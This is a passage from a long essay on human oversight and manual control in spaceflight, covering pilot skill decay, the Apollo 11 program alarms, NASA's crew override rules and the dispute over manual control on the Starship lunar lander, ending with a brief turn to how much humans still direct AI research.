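About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts had wandered 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers cannot show that inattention weakened their skills. The experiment also had no record of how well they had navigated years earlier, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

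A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor skill. Casner and colleagues had also found their pilots somewhat rusty at hand-flying. Together, the studies suggest that hand-flying skill lasts longer than the thinking that goes with it, but still needs practice.

Docking skill may fade faster. *Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment On Board Space Stations* (Johannes, 2016) reports that when cosmonauts on Mir went about 90 days without practice, their simulated dockings became significantly worse and fell below safety requirements. (This PILOT is a Russian and German project, separate from the shuttle landing trainer of the same name.) The finding is preliminary, and only five cosmonauts took part on Mir.

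This seems to conflict with the results for airline pilots, who kept most of their hand-flying skill with little practice. One likely reason is that the pilots had learned the skill far more thoroughly. Barshi describes learning with the formula R = aN<sup>−b</sup>, where R is a person's response time on attempt N, a is the time on the first attempt, and b is the rate of improvement. If b is 0.3, the tenth attempt takes half as long as the first, and the hundredth takes a quarter as long. A pilot with thousands of hours at the controls is far along this curve. A cosmonaut has to control a spacecraft's position along three axes and its rotation around three more, a skill that nobody uses on Earth outside a simulator.

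### Six months without gravity

An astronaut's performance can also fall for reasons that have little to do with practice. Moore, Dilda and colleagues tested eight astronauts in a driving simulator before and after about six months on the International Space Station (*Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*, 2019). On a winding mountain road, the astronauts spent about 9 percent of the time in the wrong lane before their flights and 26 percent within roughly a day of landing. Four days after landing, their driving was close to its preflight level.

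Twelve people who had stayed on Earth repeated the test after the same gap of about eight months and showed no significant decline. Nine people who had gone 30 hours without sleep also showed no significant decline. Moore and colleagues conclude that spaceflight caused the change, and that neither tiredness nor lack of practice alone could explain it. The eight-month comparison is imperfect because the people on Earth could presumably drive their own cars during the gap. Still, such a quick recovery is more typical of a body readjusting to gravity than of someone relearning a skill.

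On landing day, the astronauts could follow a moving target with a computer mouse as accurately as before, but their average error nearly doubled when they also had to type in codes. An astronaut might therefore pass a simple test of fitness but struggle when a second problem needs attention. Ground practice does not fully protect against this. Moore and colleagues found in earlier work that 20 percent of the first 100 shuttle missions landed outside acceptable limits, even though the pilots had made hundreds of practice landings.

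### Practising in orbit

Crews on the ISS could keep up their docking skills with an onboard simulator. Ellis says Mir had no such training facilities. Johannes describes a research simulator on Mir from 1996, but cosmonauts used it only occasionally, and the first of them had hardly trained on it because the equipment arrived during their flight. The ISS experiment gave cosmonauts five simulated dockings every month. Like Tsibliev, they had no distance or speed readings, but they started much closer to the station.

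The average accuracy score was 0.63 on Mir and 0.88 on the ISS. Monthly practice may have helped the ISS crews, but they also had better graphics and more training before launch. On a separate score for the final approach and contact, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.84. Johannes estimated that a cosmonaut's next simulated docking had, on average, an 80 percent chance of meeting every safety limit, which leaves a 20 percent chance of missing at least one.

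In their later study of 32 people on the two stations, Johannes and colleagues found no general decline in docking reliability during ISS missions of about six months. They measured reliability by multiplying a performance score by one minus an effort score, which was based on signs of strain such as heart rate. A cosmonaut who docked accurately but under great strain therefore scored lower than one who docked just as accurately but calmly. They recommend at least one session of five simulated dockings a month, and compare the repetition to practising the piano. They also note that it is hard to stay motivated to practise something one may never have to do.

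Cosmonauts do sometimes need to dock manually. In December 2015, a fault interrupted the automatic docking of a Soyuz spacecraft, and its commander, Yuri Malenchenko, docked it by hand.

Crews can also fly by hand when nothing has gone wrong. Johannes explains that cosmonauts on both stations routinely did this to move a Soyuz from one docking port to another. Engineers struggled to maintain an automatic program for every route because the station's shape kept changing. These short trips gave cosmonauts practice with a real spacecraft, which a simulator cannot fully replace.

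### Failures that nobody rehearsed

Pieters and Zaal (2019) report in *Training for Long-Duration Space Missions* that astronauts already train for about two years for a particular mission, and that their instructors cover every specific task. More practice at known tasks may not help much with an unfamiliar one. Barshi cites research showing that training in one skill helps with another only where both use the same procedures. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

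In the docking sessions on the ISS, cosmonauts flew the same five different approaches in the same order every time. Their steady scores could partly reflect familiarity with those approaches. The crew of Soyuz 25 had similarly learned to recognise the port from too few angles.

Planners sometimes leave out failures they could have foreseen. In an October 1994 memo, *Review of Russian Report on Service Module Hazards* (Oberg, 1994), James Oberg of NASA's Johnson Space Center criticised how a Russian safety analysis for a future ISS module assessed the danger of a collision during docking. By June 1997, Mir's controllers also had the near miss in March as a warning.

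The 2016 edition of NASA's *Risk of Performance Errors Due to Training Deficiencies* says that organisations often use training to make up for poor design, which gives crews more to learn. But it also argues that good training can prepare people for events that planners failed to imagine. Foale's response to the Mir collision shows how broader knowledge can help. The impact had set the station spinning, and the computer and instruments for measuring the spin were not working. According to NASA, Foale, who had a doctorate in astrophysics, held his thumb up to the stars at a window and estimated the rate using a sailor's technique and some physics. He and Lazutkin radioed the figure to Moscow, and controllers used Mir's engines to stop the spin.

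## How much of the oversight was done from the ground?

Foale needed the controllers in Moscow to stop Mir's spin. Crews have usually shared oversight with people on Earth in this way. Gerovitch argues that the Soviet dispute over automation was largely about how to divide power between the person on board and the people on the ground. American astronauts had more control over their spacecraft, but they also depended on a room full of specialists on the ground.

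### A specialist for every system

Gene Kranz ran Mission Control in Houston as flight director during the first Moon landing. Kranz (1999), in *Oral History 2 Transcript*, describes how his team divided the work of monitoring the lander. One controller tracked its fuel, another its life support and electrical power, and a third, Steve Bales, its guidance. Charles Duke, an astronaut, listened to all of them and told the crew what it needed to know. The controllers' average age was 26, and Kranz, at 36, was the oldest.

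Each controller could consult experts in a back room. Engineers from the companies that built the spacecraft, including the lander's principal designer, sat in another room nearby. Even the flight director's job was too much for one person to learn, so four flight directors split the phases of Apollo 11 between them.

Controllers made as many decisions as they could before a flight and wrote them down as mission rules. Kranz (1998) recalled that about two weeks after he joined NASA, when he knew nothing about spaceflight, his boss sent him to Cape Canaveral to write a countdown and some rules for a Mercury launch. By Apollo, the rules also had to allow for the delay in data from the Moon, which Kranz reckoned was about three seconds. A lander near the surface was too low to abort, so controllers had to set limits in advance that left time to react.

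NASA began training its ground controllers before its first crewed flight. *The Early Days of Simulation and Operations* (Miller, 2013) dates the first group set up to train them to September 1959. For Apollo, a simulation supervisor and a team of five planted failures in joint rehearsals with the crew. The supervisor sat in on planning meetings and noted where people had disagreed or had settled a question only because they were tired. He then designed a failure to test whether they would stand by their decision.

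Kranz's team rehearsed the landing for only about 40 hours. After an easy first month, the supervisor, Richard Koos, made the simulated failures harder. For a couple of weeks the controllers either waited too long and crashed or aborted when they didn't need to. Armstrong and Aldrin sometimes preferred to practise in a different simulator.

Everyone on a large team can still underestimate the same danger. In January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The test had gone badly, and Kranz told his controllers afterwards that any of them could have called it off but none had. They knew the pure oxygen in the cabin was dangerous, but had stopped worrying about it because Mercury and Gemini had flown with it safely.

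### The alarms on Apollo 11

Near the end of training, Koos set off a program alarm, a numbered code that reported trouble in the lander's computer. Bales didn't recognise it and called an abort. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* dates this to 5 July 1969, 11 days before launch.

Kranz was furious, because he thought the last rehearsals should build confidence and believed the abort was correct. Koos replied that the team should first have checked whether the computer was still navigating, steering and firing the thrusters. Kranz told Bales to write rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales called late that night to say Koos was right. The controllers spent four hours the next day practising alarms, and Bales had his deputy, Jack Garman, draw up a "cheat sheet" of the codes and their meanings, according to *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing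 Came Down to One Tough Call*.

During the real descent on 20 July, Bales had to make a difficult judgment even before the first alarm, because the lander's speed differed from the expected figure by half the amount that would require an abort. He reasoned that a guidance fault would probably make the error grow, while an error in the starting figures would leave it constant. It stayed constant, so he let the descent continue. Engineers later found that air left in the tunnel between the two spacecraft had given the lander a small push when they separated.

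About five minutes after the engine started, the computer displayed code 1202, and Armstrong asked Houston for "a reading" on it. The code meant the computer had more work than it had time for. It switched between jobs, and each job needed a block of memory to hold its unfinished work. The largest job, which calculated where the lander was and how to steer it, started again every two seconds.

Eyles explains that the landing left only about 10 percent of the computer's time free, and false signals from the electronics of a second radar were using about 13 percent. The steering job therefore could not finish before the next copy of it began, and the unfinished copies piled up until no memory block was free. A related code, 1201, meant that the computer had run out of the larger blocks it used for complex calculations.

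The computer responded by restarting itself. It resumed the latest copy of each essential job and dropped everything else. Programmers had added this feature mainly in case of hardware trouble such as a power interruption. During the first two alarms, the restart removed an optional display that Aldrin had called up, which ended the overload. Later in the descent, the essential jobs alone overloaded the computer, and three more alarms came within 40 seconds.

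Bales had to decide whether to continue. In the back room, Garman said "go", and Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up because, he said later, he was too scared to speak. Bales gave Kranz the answer, and Duke relayed it to the crew about half a minute after the alarm. Michael Collins, orbiting overhead in the command module, recalls in Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* that he was still looking up the code in his own checklist when Houston replied.

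The controllers approved the landing without knowing what had caused the alarm. Their new rule was to continue unless the alarm came too often or the lander strayed from its path, both of which they could check. The people who had written the software, listening in Massachusetts, realised that something was using up the computer's time, but events moved too fast for them to help.

George Silver, an expert on the guidance system, was watching the landing on television at home. He remembered that engineers had recorded a similar fault in tests of the first lunar module but had never corrected it. His explanation reached Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the lander was due to leave the Moon. The controllers had to decide without knowing about the fault, although someone in the organisation had known about it all along.

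People have often blamed the crew for the alarms. In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998), Adler, who also programmed the lander's computer, attributed the alarms to wrongly set radar switches. Eyles once blamed the checklist, but later concluded that the switch positions should have been harmless. He traced the fault to a design document that required two electrical signals to have the same frequency but did not require them to peak at the same time.

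The decision also owed something to luck. Koos could have planted a different failure that afternoon, and Bales had already shown that he would abort for a code he did not recognise. But the rehearsal taught the controllers to check what still worked before they gave up a landing, which would have helped with other alarms too.

### When the ground had hours

Controllers could do much more when a fault left them time. In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. Its electrical power was limited, so the crew had to switch off whatever they could spare. Kranz's team already had checklists for this because of a mistake in training for Apollo 9. The team had left the lunar module fully powered during a simulated emergency, and had no good answer when a simulation supervisor asked why.

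On Apollo 14, in 1971, controllers noticed a false signal from the lander's abort button about three hours before the descent, according to We Hack the Moon's *In Their Own Words*. If the signal returned after the engine started, the computer would abandon the landing. Eyles and others at MIT found a way around the problem (Fjeld, 2009, *Masking the Abort Discrete*).

The computer checked the button every quarter of a second, but only if a setting in its memory allowed aborts. Eyles first thought of switching that setting off, but the ignition program switched it back on 0.2 seconds after the engine started, which would leave the crew exposed to an unwanted abort while they typed the command to switch it off again. He and his colleagues found that the computer also ignored the button if an abort program was already running. The crew could therefore enter the number of an abort program before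 ignition, and the computer would ignore the button as though that program were running.

This trick also kept the computer from raising the engine to full thrust and starting its landing guidance, so Alan Shepard, the commander, had to advance the throttle by hand after 26 seconds. Edgar Mitchell then typed commands to start the guidance, disable the abort button and restore the correct program number. Engineers tested the procedure at the lander's manufacturer and again in Houston before they sent it to the crew.

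The repair left the crew somewhat less protected, because Mitchell would have had to enter more than a dozen keystrokes before he could abort with the main computer. But two astronauts preparing to land could hardly have searched the computer's program for a way around the fault and tested it on a simulator. Engineers on the ground did that, though they needed someone aboard to work the throttle.

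### Three lines of control

Soviet designers also wanted many people to oversee a flight. Chertok thought complex spacecraft needed "not just an individual, but an entire collective", by which he meant the specialists on the ground. According to Gerovitch, every critical system could be controlled in three independent ways: automatically, remotely from the ground, or manually by the cosmonaut. Automatic systems ran the main stages of a flight, and either ground controllers or the cosmonaut gave the command to move from one stage to the next.

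Three lines of control protect well against broken equipment. But cosmonauts needed permission from the ground for any critical action, so the manual line was independent only in its equipment.

American controllers sometimes took over a spacecraft too. On Apollo 5, an uncrewed test of the lunar module in January 1968, the computer shut down the descent engine seconds after it started. Controllers finished the main tests by sending commands from the ground, though each ground station could reach the craft for only eight to ten minutes per orbit. Eyles blames the shutdown on poor communication. Shortly before launch, someone had decided to open the engine's fuel valve later than usual, which delayed the build-up of thrust. Nobody had told the programmers, who could easily have made the computer wait longer before it checked the engine.

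Astronauts also needed Houston's approval at certain points, such as the start of the landing. Whether consulting the ground helped or hurt depended largely on what happened while the crew waited. On Apollo 11, the lander kept following its planned path during the half-minute before Houston answered. Houston could answer quickly because Bales and his colleagues had settled the question two weeks earlier. On Soyuz 8, the two spacecraft drifted too far apart for a manual approach while the crew waited for permission.

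Soviet ground stations could not control the whole of a flight to the Moon, so planners first intended to give cosmonauts unusually wide control. Leonov, who trained for a flight around the Moon, recalled that crews had to be able to fly every part of it by hand. The plan changed after Korolev shared the work with another organisation, which built the automatic controls. The crew would have had no access to the main computer, and their tasks shrank mostly to entering commands and checking the results. The spacecraft never carried a crew, so nobody tested the arrangement.

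### Too far to ask

Crews in low Earth orbit still rely heavily on the ground. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a NASA presentation, counts more than 50 operators and 20 on-call specialists supporting the International Space Station from Houston's control rooms, and more than 30 engineers in a separate room for investigating faults. Flight controllers cover 22 specialities. They watch the station's data, guide astronauts through procedures in real time, and advise them when a step gives an unexpected result.

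McTigue, Parisi and colleagues point out in *Extreme Problem Solving* that astronauts often cannot see the data the ground uses. Their training also encourages them to follow the ground's procedures to the letter. This makes sense when an expert can answer within seconds, but it prepares them poorly for working alone.

During a flight to Mars, experts on the ground could not answer in time. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports that a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon but up to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Apollo 11's final descent took about 12 minutes. If it had happened at Mars with a 20-minute delay, Bales would have seen the first alarm after the lander had landed or crashed. McTigue and colleagues ask readers to imagine Apollo 13 with the same delay, on a seven-month outward journey with no chance of resupply. The crew would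 wait 40 minutes for the first reply, plus the time the ground team needed to think.

Urgent faults are uncommon, but a Mars crew should expect some. Vera found that an average of 1.7 faults a year on the station needed urgent diagnosis. McTigue and colleagues had earlier counted 18 between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. At those rates, a three-year Mars mission would have three to five. This is only a rough guide, because a Mars ship would be smaller but newer than the station, and its crew could not bring in spare parts or leave early.

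Wu and Vera report on a 2018 NASA meeting about how a crew of four might cope with problems on board. The participants concentrated on unfamiliar faults in critical systems, which the crew would have to start working on at once without knowing how serious they were. They were least concerned about emergencies with a rehearsed response and slow problems that could wait for help from Earth. Written procedures offer limited help with unfamiliar faults. Vera notes that the procedures are "one failure deep", so they may not work if something else has also failed.

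NASA calls its plans for such missions Earth-independent operations, although the ground would still handle everything that wasn't urgent. Vera wants onboard software to analyse the ship's data as they arrive and help the crew find the cause of a fault. The software would have to support the judgments that flight controllers make now: how soon a fault will do harm, what the next-worst outcome would be, whether several symptoms have one cause, and what evidence would confirm it. The crew would contribute observations and possible explanations, and would need a way to hold back the ship's automatic actions, because acting on a wrong diagnosis could make the fault worse.

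McTigue and colleagues reject "Mission Control in a box", a computer that would replace the ground team, arguing that AI cannot simply reproduce the controllers' combined experience of more than 600 years. Wu and Vera also wrote that people were far better at solving new problems than any foreseeable technology. AI has advanced a lot since then, so neither judgment is a safe guide to what a future ship's computer could do. Vera's case for involving the crew is more durable, because astronauts can inspect a pump or smell smoke where engineers have fitted no sensor.

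The crew would also need to understand their ship much better than astronauts do now, including how a repair to one system might affect another. If four people divided the controllers' 22 specialities evenly, each would have to learn five or six and remember them for about three years while seldom using most of them. McTigue and colleagues suggest "just-in-time" training shortly before a task. That would suit a repair planned for the following week, but someone who has minutes to diagnose a fault must already know how the system works.

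## Can today's crews override their spacecraft, and who decides?

A crew too far from Earth to ask for help needs controls that work without that help, and engineers have to build them in the years before launch. NASA sets the requirements for these controls through human rating, its certification that a space system is fit to carry people. The requirements are listed in a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA 2023), whose first edition only moved them out of an earlier NASA document. The Administrator, who heads NASA, must certify a vehicle before it first carries a crew.

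### What the rules require

Under rule 4.4.2, a crew must be able to override the software that makes the highest-level decisions, such as switching the spacecraft to a different mode or starting an automatic abort. Under rule 4.5.1, they must also be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand.

Under NASA's definition of manual control, a crew must be able to fly any path the vehicle is capable of, and choosing among options that the computer offers does not count. A lander that showed its crew five safe-looking landing spots and let them pick one would not meet this definition. An Apollo commander probably would have had manual control when he set the lander's attitude and descent rate in P66, but probably not when he only moved the computer's target during the approach.

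The standard gives designers some choice in how to provide this. Spacecraft computers usually separate guidance, which works out where to go, from flight control, which fires the thrusters to get there. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and command the flight control system directly. NASA considers a separate flight control system more robust, because the crew could still steer if the main one failed. Mercury's mechanical linkage to a second set of thrusters offered that protection.

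The crew also need to know what the vehicle is doing. NASA says nobody can fly safely by hand without tools such as windows, video, instruments and displays. It requires engineers to check in a cockpit that these tools are good enough. Shatalov on Soyuz 8 and Tsibliev on Mir had working hand controls but no reading of distance or speed.

Each rule has exceptions. The crew need not be able to steer during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, where a small departure from the planned path could overheat the rocket or break it apart. They would usually know the safe limits only from the computer's guidance, so steering by hand would just mean following the computer's instructions. They also need not be able to steer when there is nothing to steer, as when a capsule hangs under its parachutes. The crew's power to override the software does not extend to cases where switching to manual control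 would itself cause a catastrophe.

As on Mercury, an automatic system must be able to start the escape from a failing rocket. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start the escape too, since they will probably have more information than it does.

Other rules in the standard guard against dangerous software behavior and operator mistakes. Engineers find it very hard to prove that complex software will never do anything dangerous, so NASA requires a way to limit the harm if it does. NASA also requires that no single accidental action by an operator, on board or on the ground, can cause a catastrophe, even after some other part has failed. These aims can conflict, because a control that is easy to reach in an emergency may also be easy to use by mistake.

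### How easy must it be to fly?

A spacecraft could meet all these requirements and still be so awkward to fly that only an exceptional pilot could manage it. Rule 4.5.2 therefore sets a standard for handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the vehicle by hand. Pilots rate these on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

Before a test, engineers define a task and two standards of performance, "desired" and "adequate". The pilot flies the task and then works through a series of questions:

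- Could the pilot keep control of the vehicle? If not, the rating is 10.
- Could the pilot reach adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
- Was the vehicle satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6, and otherwise it is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot picks the exact number according to how hard it was to make up for the vehicle's faults. Suppose the task is to dock within 5 centimetres of the centre of a port, and two pilots each dock 3 centimetres off centre. One needs very little extra effort and gives the vehicle a 3, while the other has to make constant small corrections and gives it a 4. Someone watching would see two equally good dockings. For a similar reason, Johannes and colleagues counted signs of strain when they scored cosmonauts on the space station.

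NASA requires a rating of 1 to 3, known as Level 1, when the flight controls are working normally. It may accept a rating of 4 to 6 if the task is difficult in any vehicle, or if a failure has already damaged the controls. This is reasonable, because designers cannot make a broken spacecraft fly like a working one. But it means that the vehicle may be hardest to fly when an emergency forces the crew to take over.

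*Lunar Lander Handling Qualities*, a NASA presentation, says that a spacecraft that handles well can reduce training costs and mission risk, but that designers had no standards for achieving a good handling rating. NASA ran six studies between 2007 and 2010 to collect evidence on lunar landing, docking and reentry.

Good handling partly makes up for skill decay, because a pilot who is out of practice has less to remember when the vehicle is easy to fly. The rating does not measure that benefit directly, however. A test pilot who has just spent a week in the simulator may give a vehicle a 2, but that score doesn't show how well an astronaut would fly it after four months without practice. The standard sets requirements for the vehicle, so a crew could have excellent controls and still be badly out of practice.

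### Hand flying on Artemis II

In April 2026, NASA tested manual control on Artemis II, which sent four astronauts around the Moon in the Orion spacecraft. On 1 April, soon after launch, the crew flew Orion by hand for about 70 minutes near the rocket's spent upper stage, which stood in for a docking target. On 4 April, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew it by hand for another 41 minutes.

Koch and Hansen used one hand controller to turn the spacecraft and another to move it in a straight line, according to Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026). Reid Wiseman, the commander, and Victor Glover were scheduled to do another test on the eighth day. Engineers wanted to use the results to refine Orion's handling before later crews have to dock it with a lunar lander.

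The crew took the controls when nothing had gone wrong. They had time to learn how the spacecraft responded, and they could hand control back to the computer. Belyayev had no such chance on Voskhod 2 before his emergency.

However, the Artemis II tests provide little evidence about landing on the Moon. A pilot who thinks a docking looks wrong can usually stop, back away and try again, but a lander close to the surface is burning fuel and may soon be too low to abort.

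### Two accidents in different directions

Boeing's Starliner capsule shows that manual control can help but has limits. In June 2024, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams flew it to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Five of its thrusters shut down during the approach, and Wilmore steered by hand for part of that time. He later said that he could no longer move the spacecraft in every direction. Flight controllers had him let go of the controls while they reset the thrusters. They recovered four of the five, and Starliner then docked automatically.

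Wilmore could keep flying a damaged spacecraft while others worked on a repair, but his controller depended on the same thrusters as the computer, so he could not have steered if too many of them had failed. NASA decided not to risk bringing the crew home in Starliner, and the spacecraft landed automatically in September with nobody aboard. NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency independently, lists propulsion failures and helium leaks among the problems that kept Starliner from being certified.

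Giving a person control of something can also cause an accident. On 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites had built to carry tourists for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California during a test flight. Its tail could swing upward to slow the craft during descent, and a lock held the tail in place until then. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, was supposed to release the lock at 1.4 times the speed of sound but released it at about 0.8 times. The force of the air pushed the tail up while the rocket was still firing. Alsbury died. The pilot, Peter Siebold, parachuted to the ground with serious injuries.

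The US National Transportation Safety Board put most of the responsibility on Scaled Composites, which had not protected the craft against a single human error. Alsbury had to recall several tasks from memory within seconds, under vibration and acceleration he had not experienced recently. Recent practice might have helped, but a mechanism that kept the lock closed below a safe speed would have prevented the accident even if he was out of practice.

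NASA's rules did not apply to SpaceShipTwo because it was a private craft, but the rule that no single accidental action may cause a catastrophe addresses much the same weakness. A mechanism that blocks such an action takes some authority away from the pilot, as the lock on Gagarin's controls did, but SpaceShipTwo's crew had no reason to release the tail while the craft was still near the speed of sound. Engineers can reasonably block an action that is always fatal at a given moment, but the choice is harder when the action is usually a mistake and occasionally the only way to survive.

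### The Starship dispute

There is now a dispute over whether to leave the crew such a choice on the next American Moon landing. Under NASA's Artemis plan, Orion will carry astronauts to lunar orbit, and a separate lander will take them to the surface. NASA has hired SpaceX to adapt its Starship rocket as a lander and Blue Origin to build another, called Blue Moon. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general published IG-26-004, an audit of both contracts.

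SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the manual control requirement, and that the auditors found the risk was getting worse. The auditors were particularly concerned that the two sides might reach the critical design review, when engineers settle a vehicle's detailed design, without a solution. Automation might then become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make expensive changes late in the project. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, an official exemption from the rule.

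The auditors, quoted by ArcaMax, said the two sides disagree about whether SpaceX is meeting the "intent" of the manual control requirement. They also called manual control part of an "essential crew survival strategy". The standard does not exempt a lander from manual control during a powered descent to the Moon, but engineers could disagree about whether a given set of commands lets the crew really control the flight path or just gives them more options.

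*The Mars Tax*, a Space Review opinion piece critical of Starship, reports the auditors' point that crews used manual control on all six Apollo landings. It also says that they had to, but they could have used an automatic program. Apollo is therefore stronger evidence for giving crews the option of manual control than for thinking they would need it.

SpaceX has good evidence that its computers can land large vehicles precisely. On 14 November 2026, an uncrewed Starship returned from 14 orbits of the Earth, slowed, turned upright and descended between two mechanical arms on its launch tower, which caught it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reports that this was the first such catch after an orbital flight. The rocket's lower stage was also supposed to return to a tower, but its engines shut down too soon. Its guidance system detected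 that it was out of position and diverted it from the tower towards the Gulf of Mexico.

A defender of automation could add that Starship would be awkward to land by hand. It is 171 feet tall, while Apollo's lander was 23, and the crew sit near the top. Klumpp's argument for letting a computer remove sideways motion in dust is stronger for Starship, because a drift that a small lander could survive might topple a tall one.

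But the Moon has no launch tower to catch the vehicle and no prepared landing pad. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that slopes near the lunar south pole can reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate only 8 degrees. Choosing the right spot may matter even more than it did on Apollo. Modern sensors could map the ground in ways Apollo's radar could not, and they might measure a slope better than an astronaut looking down from the height of a tall building. A crew would still want a way to intervene if those sensors were wrong, and would need an independent view of the ground to do so.

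### What the Crew Dragon waiver proves

NASA has already given SpaceX one exemption from the manual control requirement, for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Its crews still have some manual control. On its first crewed flight, in May 2020, Douglas Hurley steered it with a touchscreen in two short tests. NASA certified the capsule later that year, and it has flown crews regularly since.

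Crew Dragon's success shows that NASA can relax the rule without disaster, but the auditors saw an important difference between the two vehicles. SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before it flew people, which tested much of the basic design without risking lives. Those flights did not test automatic docking, because astronauts aboard the station caught the early cargo ships with a robotic arm. SpaceX tested it on an uncrewed flight of the new capsule in 2019.

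The lunar Starship will not have a comparable record before it carries a crew. SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land on the Moon once without people, but SpacePolicyOnline reports that neither test lander has to include life-support equipment or airlocks. Starship's can also leave out the lift that will carry astronauts down to the surface. The test landers will therefore weigh less than the ones that carry crews. In its test, Starship must take off again from the Moon but does not have to reach orbit, whereas Blue Origin plans to do both.

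One successful landing would also be weak statistical evidence. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA's limit for the risk of losing the crew is about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon, and 1 in 30 for a whole mission. An automatic landing system that failed one time in four would have a 75 percent chance of passing a single test. SpaceX would need about 119 landings in a row without a failure to show by flight tests alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of failure was below 1 in 40. With a failure rate of 1 in 40, the chance of that many successes in a row is (39/40)<sup>119</sup>, or just under 0.05.

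No space agency could afford that many tests, so engineers also rely on simulations, tests of individual parts and calculations. NASA's standard warns that calculated probabilities alone cannot show that a system is safe. Apollo's six successful manual landings are also too few to establish a low failure rate, and they involved a different vehicle. An override is useful because neither automated nor manual landing will have much of a record. However, the crew must be able to tell when to use it, and the danger from mistaken takeovers must not exceed the danger the override removes.

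The inspector general recommended that NASA study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. The result will depend on whether engineers treat the waiver as proof that automation can replace manual control or examine the flights that made it a reasonable risk for that capsule.

### Who has the final say?

NASA writes the requirement and can refuse to certify a lander that doesn't meet it, but in practice it shares the decision with SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* explains that the two companies design and build the landers under fixed-price contracts, while NASA remains responsible for the crew's safety. The companies also own the landers, and NASA buys the landings as a service.

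NASA has less influence over Starship's design than it had over Mercury's. The Space Review estimates that NASA is paying for less than 20 percent of Starship's development. SpaceX is developing the vehicle mainly for its own purposes, including flights to Mars, so it has less reason to change the design to suit one customer.

Turner (2026), in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*, argues that NASA's way of overseeing these contracts is good at tracking progress but gives it little leverage in a technical dispute over human rating. Auditors credit the same contracts with controlling costs. SpaceX's contract had grown by only 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent. NASA could demand more changes, but it might have to pay for them or accept a delay.

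NASA's leverage also shrinks with time. Early in a project, engineers can add a hand controller and its software fairly cheaply. Once they have built the cabin and tested the landing software, the same change may delay the flight. Turner wrote in April that SpaceX's critical design review had moved to August 2026. In May, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described NASA and SpaceX as disagreeing about manual control.

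NASA has some protection against being forced into an exemption. Under its standard, a programme must agree with "technical authorities" on how a vehicle will meet the override rule. These are safety and engineering officials whose funding does not come from the programme they oversee. But the Administrator makes the final decision on certification, and is also trying to land astronauts twice in 2028, ahead of a Chinese landing planned for 2030. The Administrator could feel pressure to accept a risk because of that schedule, even after judging the risk honestly.

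With two landers, NASA could use Blue Moon if Starship's controls were unsatisfactory, although Blue Origin had not made its own key decisions about manual control when the auditors wrote their report. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* that the agency would not choose between the landers until testing showed which was better. Creech, who manages NASA's lander programme, writes in *NASA's Human Landing System* that astronauts will test Orion with both landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and that the first landing will follow in early 2028.

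The crew will also need time to learn whatever controls the companies provide. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on its controls, according to The Space Review. The office thought this could increase the chance of losing the crew during landing.

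jatan.space's *Moon Monday issue 276* reports that Chinese astronauts are already training in a simulator of Lanyue, China's planned lander, with controls that let them override the automatic touchdown. Engineers are using the astronauts' comments to revise the lander. Creech says SpaceX's development work includes tests with crew members, and that each company will train astronauts on its own lander. But instructors cannot teach a manual landing in detail until NASA and SpaceX agree on what the crew will be able to control, and the longer the dispute lasts, the less time the crew will have to practise before 2028.

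## What do people still do as AI takes over AI research?

NASA and SpaceX are arguing over what the crew of one lander should control. At AI companies, the division of work between researchers and machines is changing from month to month. AI R&D automation means using AI to do the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues split that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI now contributes at every stage, but people still make most decisions about what to work on.

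### From idea to result

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own researchers, says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. OpenAI sorted the text its AI agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. But this is weak evidence about how much the agents influence the direction of research, because an agent can recommend one experiment over another in a sentence, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines.

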